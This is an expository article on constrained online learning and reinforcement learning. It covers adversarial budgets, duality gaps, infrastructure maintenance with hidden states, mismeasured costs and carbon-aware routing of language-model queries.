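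One method was an early relative of the primal-dual algorithms. Its penalty on delays doubled whenever the average cost so far was above the limit and halved otherwise. The other method forecast the next interruption, giving more weight to recent ones, and chose the best mix within the limit. If it was over the limit, it chose the action with the lowest forecast cost. At the same average cost, the forecasting method saved more power. This result comes from only one recording, which nobody chose to defeat the learner, but it suggests that forecasting can beat a reactive penalty when changes follow a pattern.

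### Accepting a fraction of the best reward

Since the original goal is impossible, researchers have weakened it in several ways. One is to measure the learner's α-regret, which is only a fraction α of the best total reward, minus what the learner earned.

Suppose one policy saves at least ρ in every episode, whatever happens, and no policy ever overspends by more than 1. Now mix this safe policy with the most rewarding one, giving the rewarding policy a share of ρ/(1+ρ). In the worst episode, the rewarding part overspends by ρ/(1+ρ) and the safe part saves ρ × 1/(1+ρ), which is the same amount. The mixture is therefore within budget in every episode. If rewards are never negative, it earns at least a fraction

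α = ρ/(1+ρ)

of the best reward. The learner then only has to do as well as this mixture, which never breaks the budget.

The guaranteed fraction of the best reward is small: a fifth for a margin of 0.25, about 1 per cent for a margin of 0.01, and only half even for the largest possible margin, 1. A learner may earn much more in more favourable conditions, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Several algorithms with this guarantee are "best-of-both-worlds" methods. They have the usual √T bounds if costs come from a fixed distribution and an α-regret bound if costs change arbitrarily, and the operator does not need to know which is the case. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) presents a primal-dual method that caps the Lagrange multiplier at T^(1/4), where T is the number of episodes. It requires the agent to see all rewards and costs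 after each episode, including those of actions it did not take. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and Castiglioni, 2024) removes this requirement. Its method is also primal-dual, but it updates the policy directly, which takes much less computation.

The newer algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, in *Beyond Slater's Condition*, uses no Lagrange multiplier. It estimates how much of the resource each action uses, works out which visit frequencies would meet the budget according to these estimates, and moves the policy gradually within that set. While overspending stays below a threshold of order √t after t episodes, the estimates are plain averages of past observations. Above the threshold, recent observations count for more, so the estimates catch up with current resource use. This avoids the smelter's problem, where an average over old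 data hid its overspending.

When costs change arbitrarily, this algorithm's α-regret and weak violation are both of order √T. The corresponding bounds for the 2024 primal-dual method contain a factor of 1/ρ², which is 100 for a margin of 0.1. In the newer bounds, the margin affects only α. The newer benchmark is also stronger, because it is a fraction of the best reward without a budget. But the newer definition of the margin is stricter, because every action the safe policy takes must save at least ρ.

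The violation bound applies after every episode, so it still holds if the operator stops early. It grows with the square root of the number of episodes completed and depends on the planned length of the run only through a logarithm. But for a problem the size of Rawat's factory, with episodes of 100 steps and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound improves on the trivial limit only after about 14 trillion episodes.

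In simulations with fixed cost distributions, the algorithm violated the constraints less than the linear-programming and primal-dual algorithms of Efroni and colleagues. Its regret was similar to that of the linear-programming method and lower than that of the primal-dual one.

### Comparing only with policies that never exceed the budget

Another way to weaken the goal is to compare the learner only with policies that meet the budget in every episode. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*. Their algorithm, OMDPD, has bounds of order √K on both regret and strong violation over K episodes and does not need a Slater margin.

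This is consistent with the impossibility result because the benchmark is much weaker. In the game above, a mix of actions meets the budget in a hard round only if it works at most half the time. When half of the rounds are hard, the best such mix earns 0.25 per round, while the best mix that has to meet the budget only on average earns 1.

A single bad episode can determine the benchmark. The smelter from the previous section can run at 80 per cent of capacity on a clean grid but only at 40 per cent on a dirty one. One dirty hour in 10,000 therefore limits the benchmark to 40 per cent in every hour. Its reward is then 0.64 per hour, a third less than the 0.96 the smelter could earn by meeting the cap on average. This weaker benchmark is right if exceeding the cap for even an hour damages equipment, but it is far too cautious for an annual carbon budget.

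OMDPD is a primal-dual method with an unusual penalty. Overspending raises the multiplier, savings never lower it, and the weight on further overspending grows exponentially with the multiplier. The penalty applies only to the amount above the budget, so a policy that stays within the budget incurs no penalty, however large the multiplier is. This avoids the excessive caution that a multiplier that never falls would normally cause after a bad start.

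When costs change arbitrarily, the method requires the agent to see the full costs after each episode, so it suits the smelter but not an agent that learns its costs by trial and error.

Zhu and colleagues tested OMDPD on a small simulated problem with five states and three actions. Over 3,000 episodes, strong violation grew more and more slowly, consistent with the theorem. However, the "adversarial" costs were drawn at random from seven values in each episode. The test shows how the method handles noise and sudden jumps, but not how it handles costs chosen to defeat it.

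### Letting the bound grow with the change

A guarantee of a fifth of the best reward is weak when the environment hardly changes. Stradi and colleagues point out in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints* that α-regret methods may have no sublinear regret bound against the full benchmark even when costs change only slightly. Their bandit algorithms from the previous section keep the full benchmark, but their bounds grow with C, the total distance of the costs from the best-fitting fixed costs. In the game of work and rest, C grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bounds allow an average loss per round that never shrinks to zero.

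If the operator knew C, the learner could widen the error margin on each cost estimate by about C/n after n observations, so that the best mix of actions would never appear to exceed the budget. Without knowing C, the learner may wrongly rule out the best mix for a while. If it sees the costs of all actions after each round, this error shrinks over time whichever actions it takes. The algorithm also adds a little random choice in every round, for the same reason as Si Salem's, and this gives the √T + C bounds on regret and strong violation.

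A learner that sees only the cost of the action it took cannot correct its estimates for actions it avoids. It therefore begins by trying every action about T^β times, where the operator chooses β. Regret is then of order T^β + C·T^(1−β), as long as β is at least 1/2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a million rounds and C = 1,000, setting β = 1/2 gives a regret bound of about a million, which guarantees nothing. Setting β = 3/4 lowers the regret bound to about 63,000 but raises the bound on strong violation from about 2,000 to about 33,000. Stradi and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can achieve √T + C for both regret and strong violation with this limited feedback, but they have not proved it.

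The three approaches give different guarantees for the smelter. Its reward without a cap is 1 per hour, and shutting down gives it a margin of two-thirds of its largest possible overspend, so α is 0.4. The table shows the hourly reward that each type of guarantee approaches over a long run.

| Benchmark | 0.5 per cent of hours dirty | Half of hours dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction α of the best reward without a cap | 0.40 | 0.40 |
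| Best fixed output within the cap in every hour | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Best fixed output within the cap on average | 0.96, minus a term proportional to C | 0.78, minus a term that may exceed it |

The third approach is best when disturbances are rare. If half of the hours are disturbed, its term in C can cancel the whole reward, while the other two approaches still guarantee something.

### Changing rewards with stable costs

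The impossibility result depends on costs changing. Mannor and colleagues showed that if each action's average cost is fixed, the learner can match the best fixed mix in hindsight however the rewards change. The learner can work out which mixes meet the budget, and the opponent cannot later change which ones do. A plant with known emissions but unpredictable electricity prices would be in this position.

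The result carries over to problems with states. In *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2020) gave a primal-dual algorithm with √T bounds on regret and weak violation when rewards change arbitrarily and costs come from a fixed distribution. The agent sees the full reward and cost functions after each episode. They cite the 2009 counterexample to explain why they don't let costs change arbitrarily too. If the operator also has a safe policy, an algorithm by Zuo and Stradi can keep the expected cost within budget in every episode under changing rewards.

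However, one step of the earlier square-root proof fails when rewards change. That step assumes that an agent can earn more than the best policy within budget only by overspending. Suppose the power plant's dirty fuel earns 1 in odd-numbered episodes and 0.1 in even-numbered ones, and its cap is still 0.3. A plant that burns dirty fuel 60 per cent of the time in odd episodes and never in even ones has a weak violation of zero and earns an average of 0.3 per episode. The best fixed policy burns dirty fuel 30 per cent of the time and earns an average of 0.165. The plant's regret is negative even though it doesn't overspend overall, so a bound on regret plus weighted overspending is no longer enough to limit overspending.

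The newer proofs directly bound the dual variable, which is the weight placed on spending. When this weight is high, the agent mainly tries to save, so it soon spends less than the budget and the weight falls again. This requires a policy that can change quickly, so the algorithms mix a little random choice into it. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* also shrinks the dual variable by a small fraction in every episode. This replaces the usual ceiling on the dual variable, so the operator does not need to know the Slater margin.

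That algorithm is for environments that behave like a blend of d known models. Its regret is of order dH^1.5 √K, which matches the best possible rate for learning without a budget, up to logarithmic factors. But this rate applies only when d is at least of order H^3.5/ρ². With episodes of H = 100 steps and a margin of ρ = 17, d must be at least about 35,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, proved the first sublinear bounds for changing rewards in linear CMDPs, where known features of each state and action determine what happens next. Their bounds are of order K^(3/4). Mixing in random choice keeps the dual variable small, but each time the algorithm does so, the range of policies it might produce grows, and the proof has to control the estimation error for all of them. Yu and colleagues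 therefore mix it in only at long intervals, which slows the dual variable's response. In October 2026, *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* improved the bounds to order √K.

### Changing rewards with a hard stop

If the process stops when the budget runs out, changing rewards alone can defeat the learner. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two arms and a budget of half the number of rounds. One arm earns nothing and uses nothing. The other uses one unit of budget each time and earns 0.5 in the first half of the run. In the second half, it earns either 1 every time or nothing.

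Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and 500 units. If the later rewards are high, the best fixed mix uses the second arm half the time and earns 375. If they are zero, the best fixed mix uses the second arm every time and earns 250 before the budget runs out. The learner has to decide how much to spend in the first half before seeing the later rewards. Its best choice is to spend 400 units, which earn 200, and keep 100. It then earns 300 in total if the later rewards are high and 200 if they are zero. In both cases, the best fixed mix earns 1.25 times as much as the learner.

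The costs in this example never change, so in a CMDP the learner could match its benchmark. A fixed policy in a CMDP has to meet the budget on average over the whole run, so it can use the second arm only half the time, whereas the knapsack benchmark can spend the whole budget in the first half and then stop.

The learner does much worse on more elaborate versions of the example. Immorlica and colleagues measure performance by the competitive ratio, the benchmark's reward divided by the learner's. They proved that no algorithm can keep this ratio below order log T on every problem with T rounds. Their algorithm matches this rate when the number of resources is fixed. For a million rounds, log T is about 14, so if the constants are 1, the algorithm is guaranteed about 7 per cent of the benchmark's reward.

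The algorithm treats the problem as a game between two learners, one that chooses arms and one that chooses which resource to penalise. The right strength of the penalty depends on how much the benchmark earns per unit of budget. This is unknown in advance, so the algorithm picks a value at random. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), it earns a constant fraction of the benchmark's reward when this value is close to correct.

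The benchmark here is the best fixed mix of arms. Immorlica and colleagues also considered the best policy that may switch arms at any time, but in one of their examples that policy earns at least T/B² times as much as any learner, where T is the number of rounds and B is the budget. With a million rounds and a budget of 100 units, T/B² is 100.

*Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) reports that the ratio originally grew in proportion to the number of resources, m, and that a 2020 analysis replaced m with log m. For 100 resources, this reduces the factor from 100 to about 5. The paper also describes related allocation problems in which the learner has more information when it makes each decision. Algorithms for some of these problems can guarantee a constant fraction of the best reward even when conditions change arbitrarily.

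## Hidden states and mismeasured costs: maintaining infrastructure on a budget

So far, the agent could see the state of its environment and usually had an unbiased record of what it spent. An agent that maintains bridges or sewers often lacks both kinds of information. Damage builds up out of sight, inspections can miss it, and the cost the agent has to limit may be a risk that can't be measured directly.

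A decision problem with hidden states is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. After each action, the agent receives an observation o whose probability depends on the hidden state. It can summarise everything it has done and seen in a belief, which assigns a probability b(s) to each hidden state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

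The sum predicts how the state has changed, and the factor in front of it corrects the prediction using the observation.

In *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020) trained agents to maintain a ten-component structure over 50 simulated years. The table shows how often an inspection in their model reports each condition.

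| True condition | Reported intact | Reported minor damage | Reported major damage | Reported severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| Minor damage | 11% | 77% | 9% | 3% |
| Major damage | 2% | 16% | 70% | 12% |
| Severe damage | 1% | 2% | 13% | 84% |

Suppose the agent believes that a component has a 70 per cent chance of being intact, and chances of 20, 8 and 2 per cent of having minor, major or severe damage. An inspection then reports major damage. The probability of major damage rises to 62 per cent, but there is still a 35 per cent chance that the component has minor damage or none, so repairing it may waste money.

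### A hard budget for money and a price for risk

The ten components form four links between two points, and the system fails when no route remains. A failure immediately costs 50 times as much as rebuilding the system, plus 2.5 times the rebuilding cost for each year the system stays down. Every year, the agent can leave each component alone, partly repair it or replace it, and can also inspect any component it does not replace. That makes five options per component and nearly 10 million combinations for the whole system. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou therefore use an actor-critic method with a separate neural network, or actor, for each component. Each actor takes the beliefs about all ten components as input, and another network, the critic, estimates long-run costs.

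They studied two kinds of limit. One is a budget for inspections and repairs in each five-year period, set between 5 and 30 per cent of the cost of rebuilding the system. The actors observe how much they have spent in the current period, and if their chosen actions would exceed the budget, the simulation replaces those actions with doing nothing. This enforces the budget as a hard limit, so it needs no Lagrange multiplier.

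The other limit applies to risk, defined as the expected discounted losses from damage and failure over the 50 years. For this limit the method is primal-dual, with a price λ on these losses. After each simulated run, the usual update adjusts λ by comparing the run's discounted losses with the limit, using a step size of 0.00001. The actors and the critic learn from stored data produced by earlier policies, but the price update uses only runs of the current policy, because reweighting old runs many years long would make the loss estimates too noisy.

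Money and risk need different treatment because a single number is enough to track what the agent has spent, but a hard limit on losses would require tracking their whole distribution.

Without either limit, the learned policy did much better than seven conventional maintenance rules. The best of these rules inspects components when the probability of system failure passes a threshold, then repairs those most likely to fail. Its total cost was about 42 per cent higher than the learned policy's. This comparison shows the value of flexible inspections but does not test the price or the budget.

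Budgets above 25 per cent of the rebuilding cost made almost no difference. Under tighter budgets, the agents inspected less so they could still afford a replacement, which costs 10 per cent. Lowering the budget from 20 to 15 per cent raised risk considerably but hardly reduced maintenance spending over the 50 years. The average probability of failure peaked just before each new budget period. In one run, a component failed in year 38 and the agent could not afford to replace it until year 40.

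Risk limits above 2.75 times the rebuilding cost had practically no effect. Limits below twice that cost required such frequent replacements that Andriotis and Papakonstantinou considered the policies unrealistic.

### When no price gives the best policy

Paternain and colleagues proved that, for a single agent that sees the state, replacing the budget constraint with the right penalty on spending loses no reward. This result may not hold when several agents act independently.

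Suppose a repair needs two crews. Sending each crew costs 1, a finished repair earns 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 1. If the crews decide independently, going with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is pq and the expected cost is p + q. Their best choice within the budget is p = q = 1/2, which gives an expected reward of 1/4. If they could coordinate, they would go together half the time, which has the same expected cost but an expected reward of 1/2.

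The Lagrangian is

L = pq − λ(p + q − 1)

The score is highest when both crews always go if λ is below 1/2, and when neither goes if λ is above 1/2. At λ = 1/2, both choices score 1/2, while the best policy within the budget scores only 1/4. No value of λ therefore makes independent crews choose that policy. The lowest upper bound that any λ gives is 1/2, so the duality gap is 1/4.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such gaps can occur and gave an example with a gap of 3/4. Their bound on violation for a primal-dual method contains a term proportional to the gap, which does not shrink however long the method runs. In another example, the primal-dual method produces only policies that break the constraint, while a method without dual variables converges to the best policy. In a third example, the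 reverse happens.

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou's ten actors also make their random choices independently, so using a Lagrange multiplier for risk may leave a duality gap there as well, even though the actors share the same beliefs. The two crews could close the gap by tossing one coin before each episode and both following the result, but they would then meet the budget only on average over the tosses.

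A lack of memory causes the same problem. Suppose a single crew needs two years to finish a repair but can't see or remember whether it did the first half. If p and q are now the probabilities of working in each year, the formulas are identical and the gap is again 1/4. A crew with a memory would start half the time and always finish what it started.

A memoryless policy chooses actions from the latest observation alone. According to *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022), the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses the whole history, but it came within 20 per cent of the best on 60 per cent of the test problems, none of which had a budget. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that adding a memory to the state gives such a policy limited memory. One bit of memory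 is enough in the repair example.

A belief contains everything in the history that matters for future decisions. If a single agent treats its belief as the state, it faces an ordinary CMDP, and the gap disappears. The difficulty is the number of beliefs. One component in the simulated structure can have up to 16 combinations of action and observation each year, so there can be about a trillion possible histories after ten years.

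Accurate beliefs also require the right transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a duality gap appears because a policy has to meet its constraint for a range of these probabilities. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Dividing up the budget without a price

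Fard and Yuan (2025), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints*, chose not to rely on multipliers. They cite Chen and colleagues' duality gap and the tendency of primal-dual training to oscillate or settle on a poor policy. Fixed penalties do not guarantee that a plan stays within budget either. (They describe Andriotis and Papakonstantinou's method as pricing its annual and life-cycle budgets, but that method prices only risk.)

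Their own method splits each year's decision in two. One network sets how much to spend this year, leaving at least the required minimum for later years. A second gives each asset a priority score, and a small optimisation program picks the assets to maintain within that year's budget. The plan can't exceed the budget as long as the listed costs are correct.

Fard and Yuan tested this on sewers in Ontario, with a budget of $500,000 over five years and between $95,000 and $105,000 in each year. The agent chose which areas to flush. For ten areas, a solver had found the best of about 2.2 million affordable plans, with an average condition of 1.4687 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The new method never found that plan in 100 training runs, but 86 of them ended with a single plan that scored 1.4691. Ordinary deep Q-learning, choosing only among affordable actions, found the best plan 9 times but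 was slightly worse on average.

With 20 areas, the new method's average was 1.54, compared with 1.81 for deep Q-learning, which had to choose among 7,448 affordable combinations each year. The results show that dividing the decision helps with large networks, but Fard and Yuan did not test a method with a learned price, so the results don't show whether one would have done worse. They also assume that the agent knows each asset's condition exactly, and leave uncertain inspections to future work.

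### Planning with beliefs and a price

When a simulator of the problem is available, an agent can plan from its current belief instead of calculating a policy for every possible belief in advance. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) does this with Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and runs more simulations of promising actions. The algorithm scores each action by its estimated reward minus λ times its estimated cost, and raises λ after a simulation if the estimated cost is above the limit. If several actions score about the same, it chooses among them at random, with probabilities that bring the expected cost to the limit.

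After each real action, the algorithm resets the cost limit to the expected cost of following its plan from the new belief onwards. The limit can therefore rise if an observation reveals that future costs will be high, so the original limit holds in expectation but individual runs can exceed it.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars rover that collects good rocks without knowing in advance which ones are good. The rover incurs a cost when it checks a rock or makes an unproductive move, and its expected cost may not exceed 1. The table compares the algorithm with an earlier planner that had ten minutes to prepare a policy beforehand.

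| Number of hidden states | Average cost, tree search | Expected cost, earlier planner |
|---|---|---|
| 3,201 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 12,544 | 0.56 | 1.20 |
| 247,808 | 0.09 | no result |
| 7,372,800 | 0.69 | no result |

In a version of the video game Pong with visible states, the average cost was 25.4, exceeding the limit of 20. The proof shows only that, under certain assumptions, the Lagrange multiplier approaches its best value as the number of simulations grows indefinitely, so it gives no guarantee for a planner that has a second to choose an action.

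Another weakness is that the whole search tree uses a single dual variable, the penalty weight on resource use. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, show that this can make the search short-sighted and lead to poor decisions. They give each history its own dual variable and update these variables recursively through the tree. Their method improved exploration and led to safer outcomes on a toy example and two large problems.

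### Learning how the hidden state changes

These planners need a simulator, and Andriotis and Papakonstantinou assume that the deterioration model is known. Learning such a model from scratch can be impractically slow, because in the worst case the number of samples an agent needs to learn a POMDP grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if a lock opens only after 30 correct choices between two buttons and gives no sign of progress before then, there are about a billion possible sequences, and each failed attempt rules out only one.

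Some conditions rule out such cases. One is that the problem is weakly revealing, meaning that any two different beliefs lead to noticeably different probabilities for the next observation. Learning without a budget then takes a number of episodes that is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. An agent that inspected every component every year would meet this condition. But in a year without inspections, all components that still work look the same.

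Zaccaria and colleagues give the first finite-time bounds on both lost reward and overspending for constrained POMDPs with an unknown model. They use a different condition, uniform filter stability. Whenever two agents with different beliefs take the same action and see the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by at least a fraction κ. Old information then fades quickly, so an agent can treat its last l actions and observations as the state and run an ordinary primal-dual method.

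Ignoring everything older changes the expected total cost of a policy by at most

δ = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and each step costs at most 1. For fixed κ and fixed numbers of actions and observations, the number of possible windows grows only polynomially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the agent looks, and with the accuracy required.

The theorem also needs a Slater margin ξ and a procedure that estimates the value of every action in every window with an average error of at most ε. After K updates, the average overspend per policy is then at most of order

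max(0, b′ − b + δ) + ε + 1/√K

where b is the real budget and b′ is the budget used in training. Setting b′ = b − δ removes the first term, provided that ξ is more than 2δ. The bound on lost reward contains similar terms divided by the remaining margin. This is a bound on weak violation, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the final policy.

The stability condition is hard to meet for infrastructure. In Andriotis and Papakonstantinou's model, a young component of the most durable type has about a 98 per cent chance of staying intact for another year. If nobody inspects or repairs it, the gap between two different beliefs about its condition shrinks by at most 10 per cent in a year, so κ is below 0.1. Even if κ were 0.1, keeping δ below 1 per cent of the largest possible cost would require a window of 86 years with their discount factor of 0.975, while the structure's planning period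 is 50 years.

A κ of 0.5 would shorten the window to 13 years, but one component could then have up to 4.5 quadrillion different windows. Zaccaria and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 49 cells with five possible observations, and longer windows improved the results there. An agent that knows the deterioration model does not need a window, because its belief already includes the older information.

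### A meter that reads low

The estimation error ε in Zaccaria and colleagues' bound does not shrink with more updates. The ledger rule limits only the recorded overspend, so if the recorded cost of every episode is too low by β, the missing amounts add up:

true total overspend ≤ λ_{K+1}/η + βK

Suppose an emissions meter reads 3 per cent low and the budget is 1 tonne per episode. When the meter shows 1 tonne, the plant has emitted 1/0.97, or about 1.031 tonnes, so β is about 0.031. Assume the bound on the metered overspend is 5√K tonnes, as in an earlier example.

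| Episodes | Limit on metered overspend | Limit on true overspend | True overspend as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 tonnes | 825 tonnes | 8.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 tonnes | 36,000 tonnes | 3.6% |
| 100,000,000 | 50,000 tonnes | 3.1 million tonnes | 3.1% |

After about 28,000 episodes, the meter error contributes more to the limit than learning does. A larger step size or a better algorithm can't correct it, because the ledger shows no overspend. A hard stop that relies on the same meter would also come too late.

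Independent random errors that average zero are much less harmful, because they largely cancel over a long run.

The operator can protect the budget by setting the algorithm's cap to 0.97 tonnes. The tightening that offsets learning errors can shrink as the run gets longer, but this 3 per cent tightening has to stay. If the meter could be wrong by 3 per cent in either direction and in fact reads 3 per cent high, the plant will leave about 6 per cent of its real budget unused.

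The error can be much larger if it affects some actions more than others, because the agent will favour whatever the meter undercounts. In the earlier example with three fuels, the best plan used dirty fuel for 125 rounds and gas, metered at 0.2 tonnes per round, for 875. If unmetered leaks raise gas's true emissions to 0.5 tonnes per round, the plant emits 562 tonnes while its meter shows 300.

Model estimates carry the same risk, whether they are of the carbon emissions from a language-model query or the damage to a bridge. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou adjust their Lagrange multiplier using the losses their model predicts from current beliefs about the components' condition. If real components deteriorate faster than the model assumes, the multiplier can hold the predicted risk at its limit while the true risk exceeds it.

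### Readings that arrive late

If accurate readings arrive d episodes late, the price has not yet responded to the last d episodes. The ledger rule becomes

total overspend ≤ λ_{K+1}/η + d × (largest possible overspend in one episode)

The extra term does not grow with K. But a delay can also make the price unstable, and the first term is useful only if the price stays bounded.

With a step size of 0.01, the smelter from the section on drifting environments overspent by 20 tonnes in total when the grid turned dirty. If its readings arrive 720 hours late, it emits 0.4 tonnes too much an hour, or 288 tonnes in all, before the price reacts. The price then keeps rising for 720 hours after emissions have fallen back to the cap. On a dirty grid, the resulting swings fade only if the delay is at most 78 hours. With a longer delay, they grow until the price hits zero or the smelter shuts down. For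 the swings to fade with a 720-hour delay, the step size would have to be about 0.001, which would make the price respond more slowly to later changes too.

Counting missing readings as zero causes a lasting bias. Losing 3 per cent of readings at random then has the same effect on average as a meter that reads 3 per cent low.

The smelter can avoid most of the delay by updating its price immediately with an estimate based on its power use and the published carbon intensity, then correcting the ledger when the true reading arrives. If the estimate is 3 per cent too low, it misses about 0.024 tonnes per hour, but only for the 720 hours still awaiting a reading, so the uncounted emissions stay at about 17 tonnes however long the smelter runs.

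## Routing language-model queries under a carbon budget

The price can also respond late because of how an algorithm tracks resource use, even if every reading arrives on time. This happens in GAR-PD, a program that chooses which of several language models answers each query while keeping average emissions within a budget. *GAR* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) proposed it for services that run models of different sizes.

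GAR-PD uses a dual variable in the same way as the methods above, but it does not use reinforcement learning to learn a policy. Three small predictors, fitted to past data, estimate each language model's chance of answering correctly, response time and emissions. During operation, GAR-PD updates only the dual variable.

For each query, the router first rules out models whose predicted accuracy is below a floor or whose predicted response time is above a limit L. From the rest, it picks the model with the lowest value of

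α_q (1 − p) + α_ℓ ℓ/L + λc/b

Here p is the predicted chance of a correct answer, ℓ the predicted response time, c the predicted emissions in grams and b the budget per request. The two α weights set how much accuracy and speed count. As a precaution, the router adds 10 per cent to c and 5 per cent to ℓ.

After the model answers, the router records the actual emissions and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (A − b)/b)

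A is the average emissions per request over the last 100 requests. In their tests, Sheshanarayana and colleagues set η to 0.05 and b to 65 per cent of a baseline's emissions.

### How a rolling average delays the price

Suppose the budget is an average of 1 g per request and the router has two models. The large one emits 2.5 g per request and is right 74 per cent of the time, and the small one emits 0.5 g and is right 60 per cent of the time. If α_q is 1 and response times don't matter, the large model is the better choice when the Lagrange multiplier on emissions is below 0.07 per gram. The best mix within the budget sends one request in four to the large model.

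| After request | Model used | Rolling average A | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | large | 1.00 g | 0 |
| 51 | large | 1.28 g | 0.08 |
| 100 | small | 1.52 g | 1.06 |
| 126 | small | 1.00 g | 1.39 |
| 151 | small | 0.50 g | 1.06 |
| 191 | small | 0.50 g | 0.06 |

The Lagrange multiplier stays at zero for the first 40 requests because the update compares their total emissions with the allowance for 100 requests. By the time the router switches models, it has emitted 127.5 g against an allowance of 51 g. It then uses the small model for 140 requests, far more than it needs to bring the rolling average back within budget.

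After that, the router settles into a cycle of 37 requests to the large model and 121 to the small one. Emissions over a cycle average 0.97 g per request, but the rolling average exceeds the budget after more than half of the requests and peaks at 1.24 g. If the update used only the latest request, the router would almost immediately settle into sending one request in every four to the large model, and its total overspend would never exceed 2.5 g.

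The window causes this because each request's emissions enter 100 successive updates, with a weight of one hundredth in each. The price eventually moves as far as under the ordinary update, but it takes 100 requests to get there. The ledger rule therefore needs an extra term:

total overspend ≤ bλ/η + 49.5 × (highest emissions of any request)

The extra term accounts for recent emissions that the price does not yet fully reflect. In the example, it is 124 g no matter how long the router runs.

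Real traffic would make these swings smaller. A large model improves the answers to some queries more than others, so a rising carbon penalty would move queries to the small model a few at a time instead of all at once.

### When the carbon budget gives way

GAR-PD puts the accuracy floor and the response-time limit ahead of the carbon budget. If only the largest model meets the floor, the router uses it however much carbon it emits. If no model meets both requirements, the router picks the one that comes closest, with accuracy taking priority over speed. For a hard question, that will often be a large model, so the fallback can take emissions over the budget.

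The router does record this excess, and it has to offset it by using less carbon on later queries. If the first 300 queries in the example were so hard that only the large model qualified, the price would make the router send nearly all of the next 900 to the small model. Users with ordinary questions would then get worse answers because earlier users had asked hard ones. If hard queries kept coming, the price and the total overspend would grow without limit.

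Sheshanarayana and colleagues leave a full regret analysis to future work, noting that the router makes discrete choices under a rolling budget. GAR-PD therefore has no proven bound on how much reward it loses or how far it overspends.

### Emissions, accuracy and missing figures

Sheshanarayana and colleagues tested the router with five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest used 2.2 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens and the largest used 12. The queries came from six standard datasets, including ones on school mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, with 800 test questions from each.

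| Method | Accuracy | Emissions per request | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model every time | 74.1% | 2.750 g | 426 ms |
| Smallest model every time | 59.2% | 0.476 g | 769 ms |
| Most accurate model that meets the requirements | 74.3% | 2.474 g | 981 ms |
| GAR-Fixed (a cap on each request) | 69.2% | 0.694 g | 670 ms |
| GAR-PD | 73.7% | 0.712 g | 703 ms |

GAR-PD emitted 74 per cent less than the largest model alone and was almost as accurate. It was also 4.5 percentage points more accurate than GAR-Fixed at nearly the same emissions. This suggests that it helps to allow higher emissions for some queries than for others, although the two methods also differ in how they choose a model. GAR-Fixed always takes the qualifying model with the lowest emissions, whereas GAR-PD also weighs accuracy and speed.

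The largest model answered faster than the smallest, probably because the answers came from two different hosting services. The response times are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on one company's own machines.

These results do not show whether GAR-PD kept to its budget. Sheshanarayana and colleagues report neither the rolling averages nor the price, and they don't name the baseline that defines the budget. If the baseline was the largest model, the budget was 1.79 g and GAR-PD emitted 60 per cent less than allowed. But then the price would have been zero most of the time, and carbon would have had almost no influence on the choice of model. That is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which removing the carbon predictor raised emissions to 1.794 g.

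A budget of about 0.7 g would fit both figures, but it implies a baseline of about 1.1 g, and none of the methods compared emits that amount. The closest is a hypothetical router that knows the outcomes in advance and emits 1.036 g. With that baseline, GAR-PD would have been 6 per cent over budget.

In the introduction, Sheshanarayana and colleagues also promise tests with miscalibrated predictions and a changing mix of queries, both of which matter in practice, but the paper contains no such results. They acknowledge that public data on carbon intensity can be several hours old, and a lasting error in these data would affect the budget as a meter that reads low would.

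### Conversations make switching expensive

GAR-PD treats each query as independent. In a conversation, however, the computer that served the earlier turns keeps a processed copy of them, called a cache. A different model, or the same model in a different data centre, has to process the whole history again.

*Context Is Not Free* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the added emissions on a set of real conversations. About 40 per cent of queries came with at least 4,000 tokens of history. For histories of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, losing the cache raised a query's emissions by a median of 231 per cent. With 4,000 tokens of history, moving a query to another region reduced emissions only if that region's grid was at least 68 per cent cleaner.

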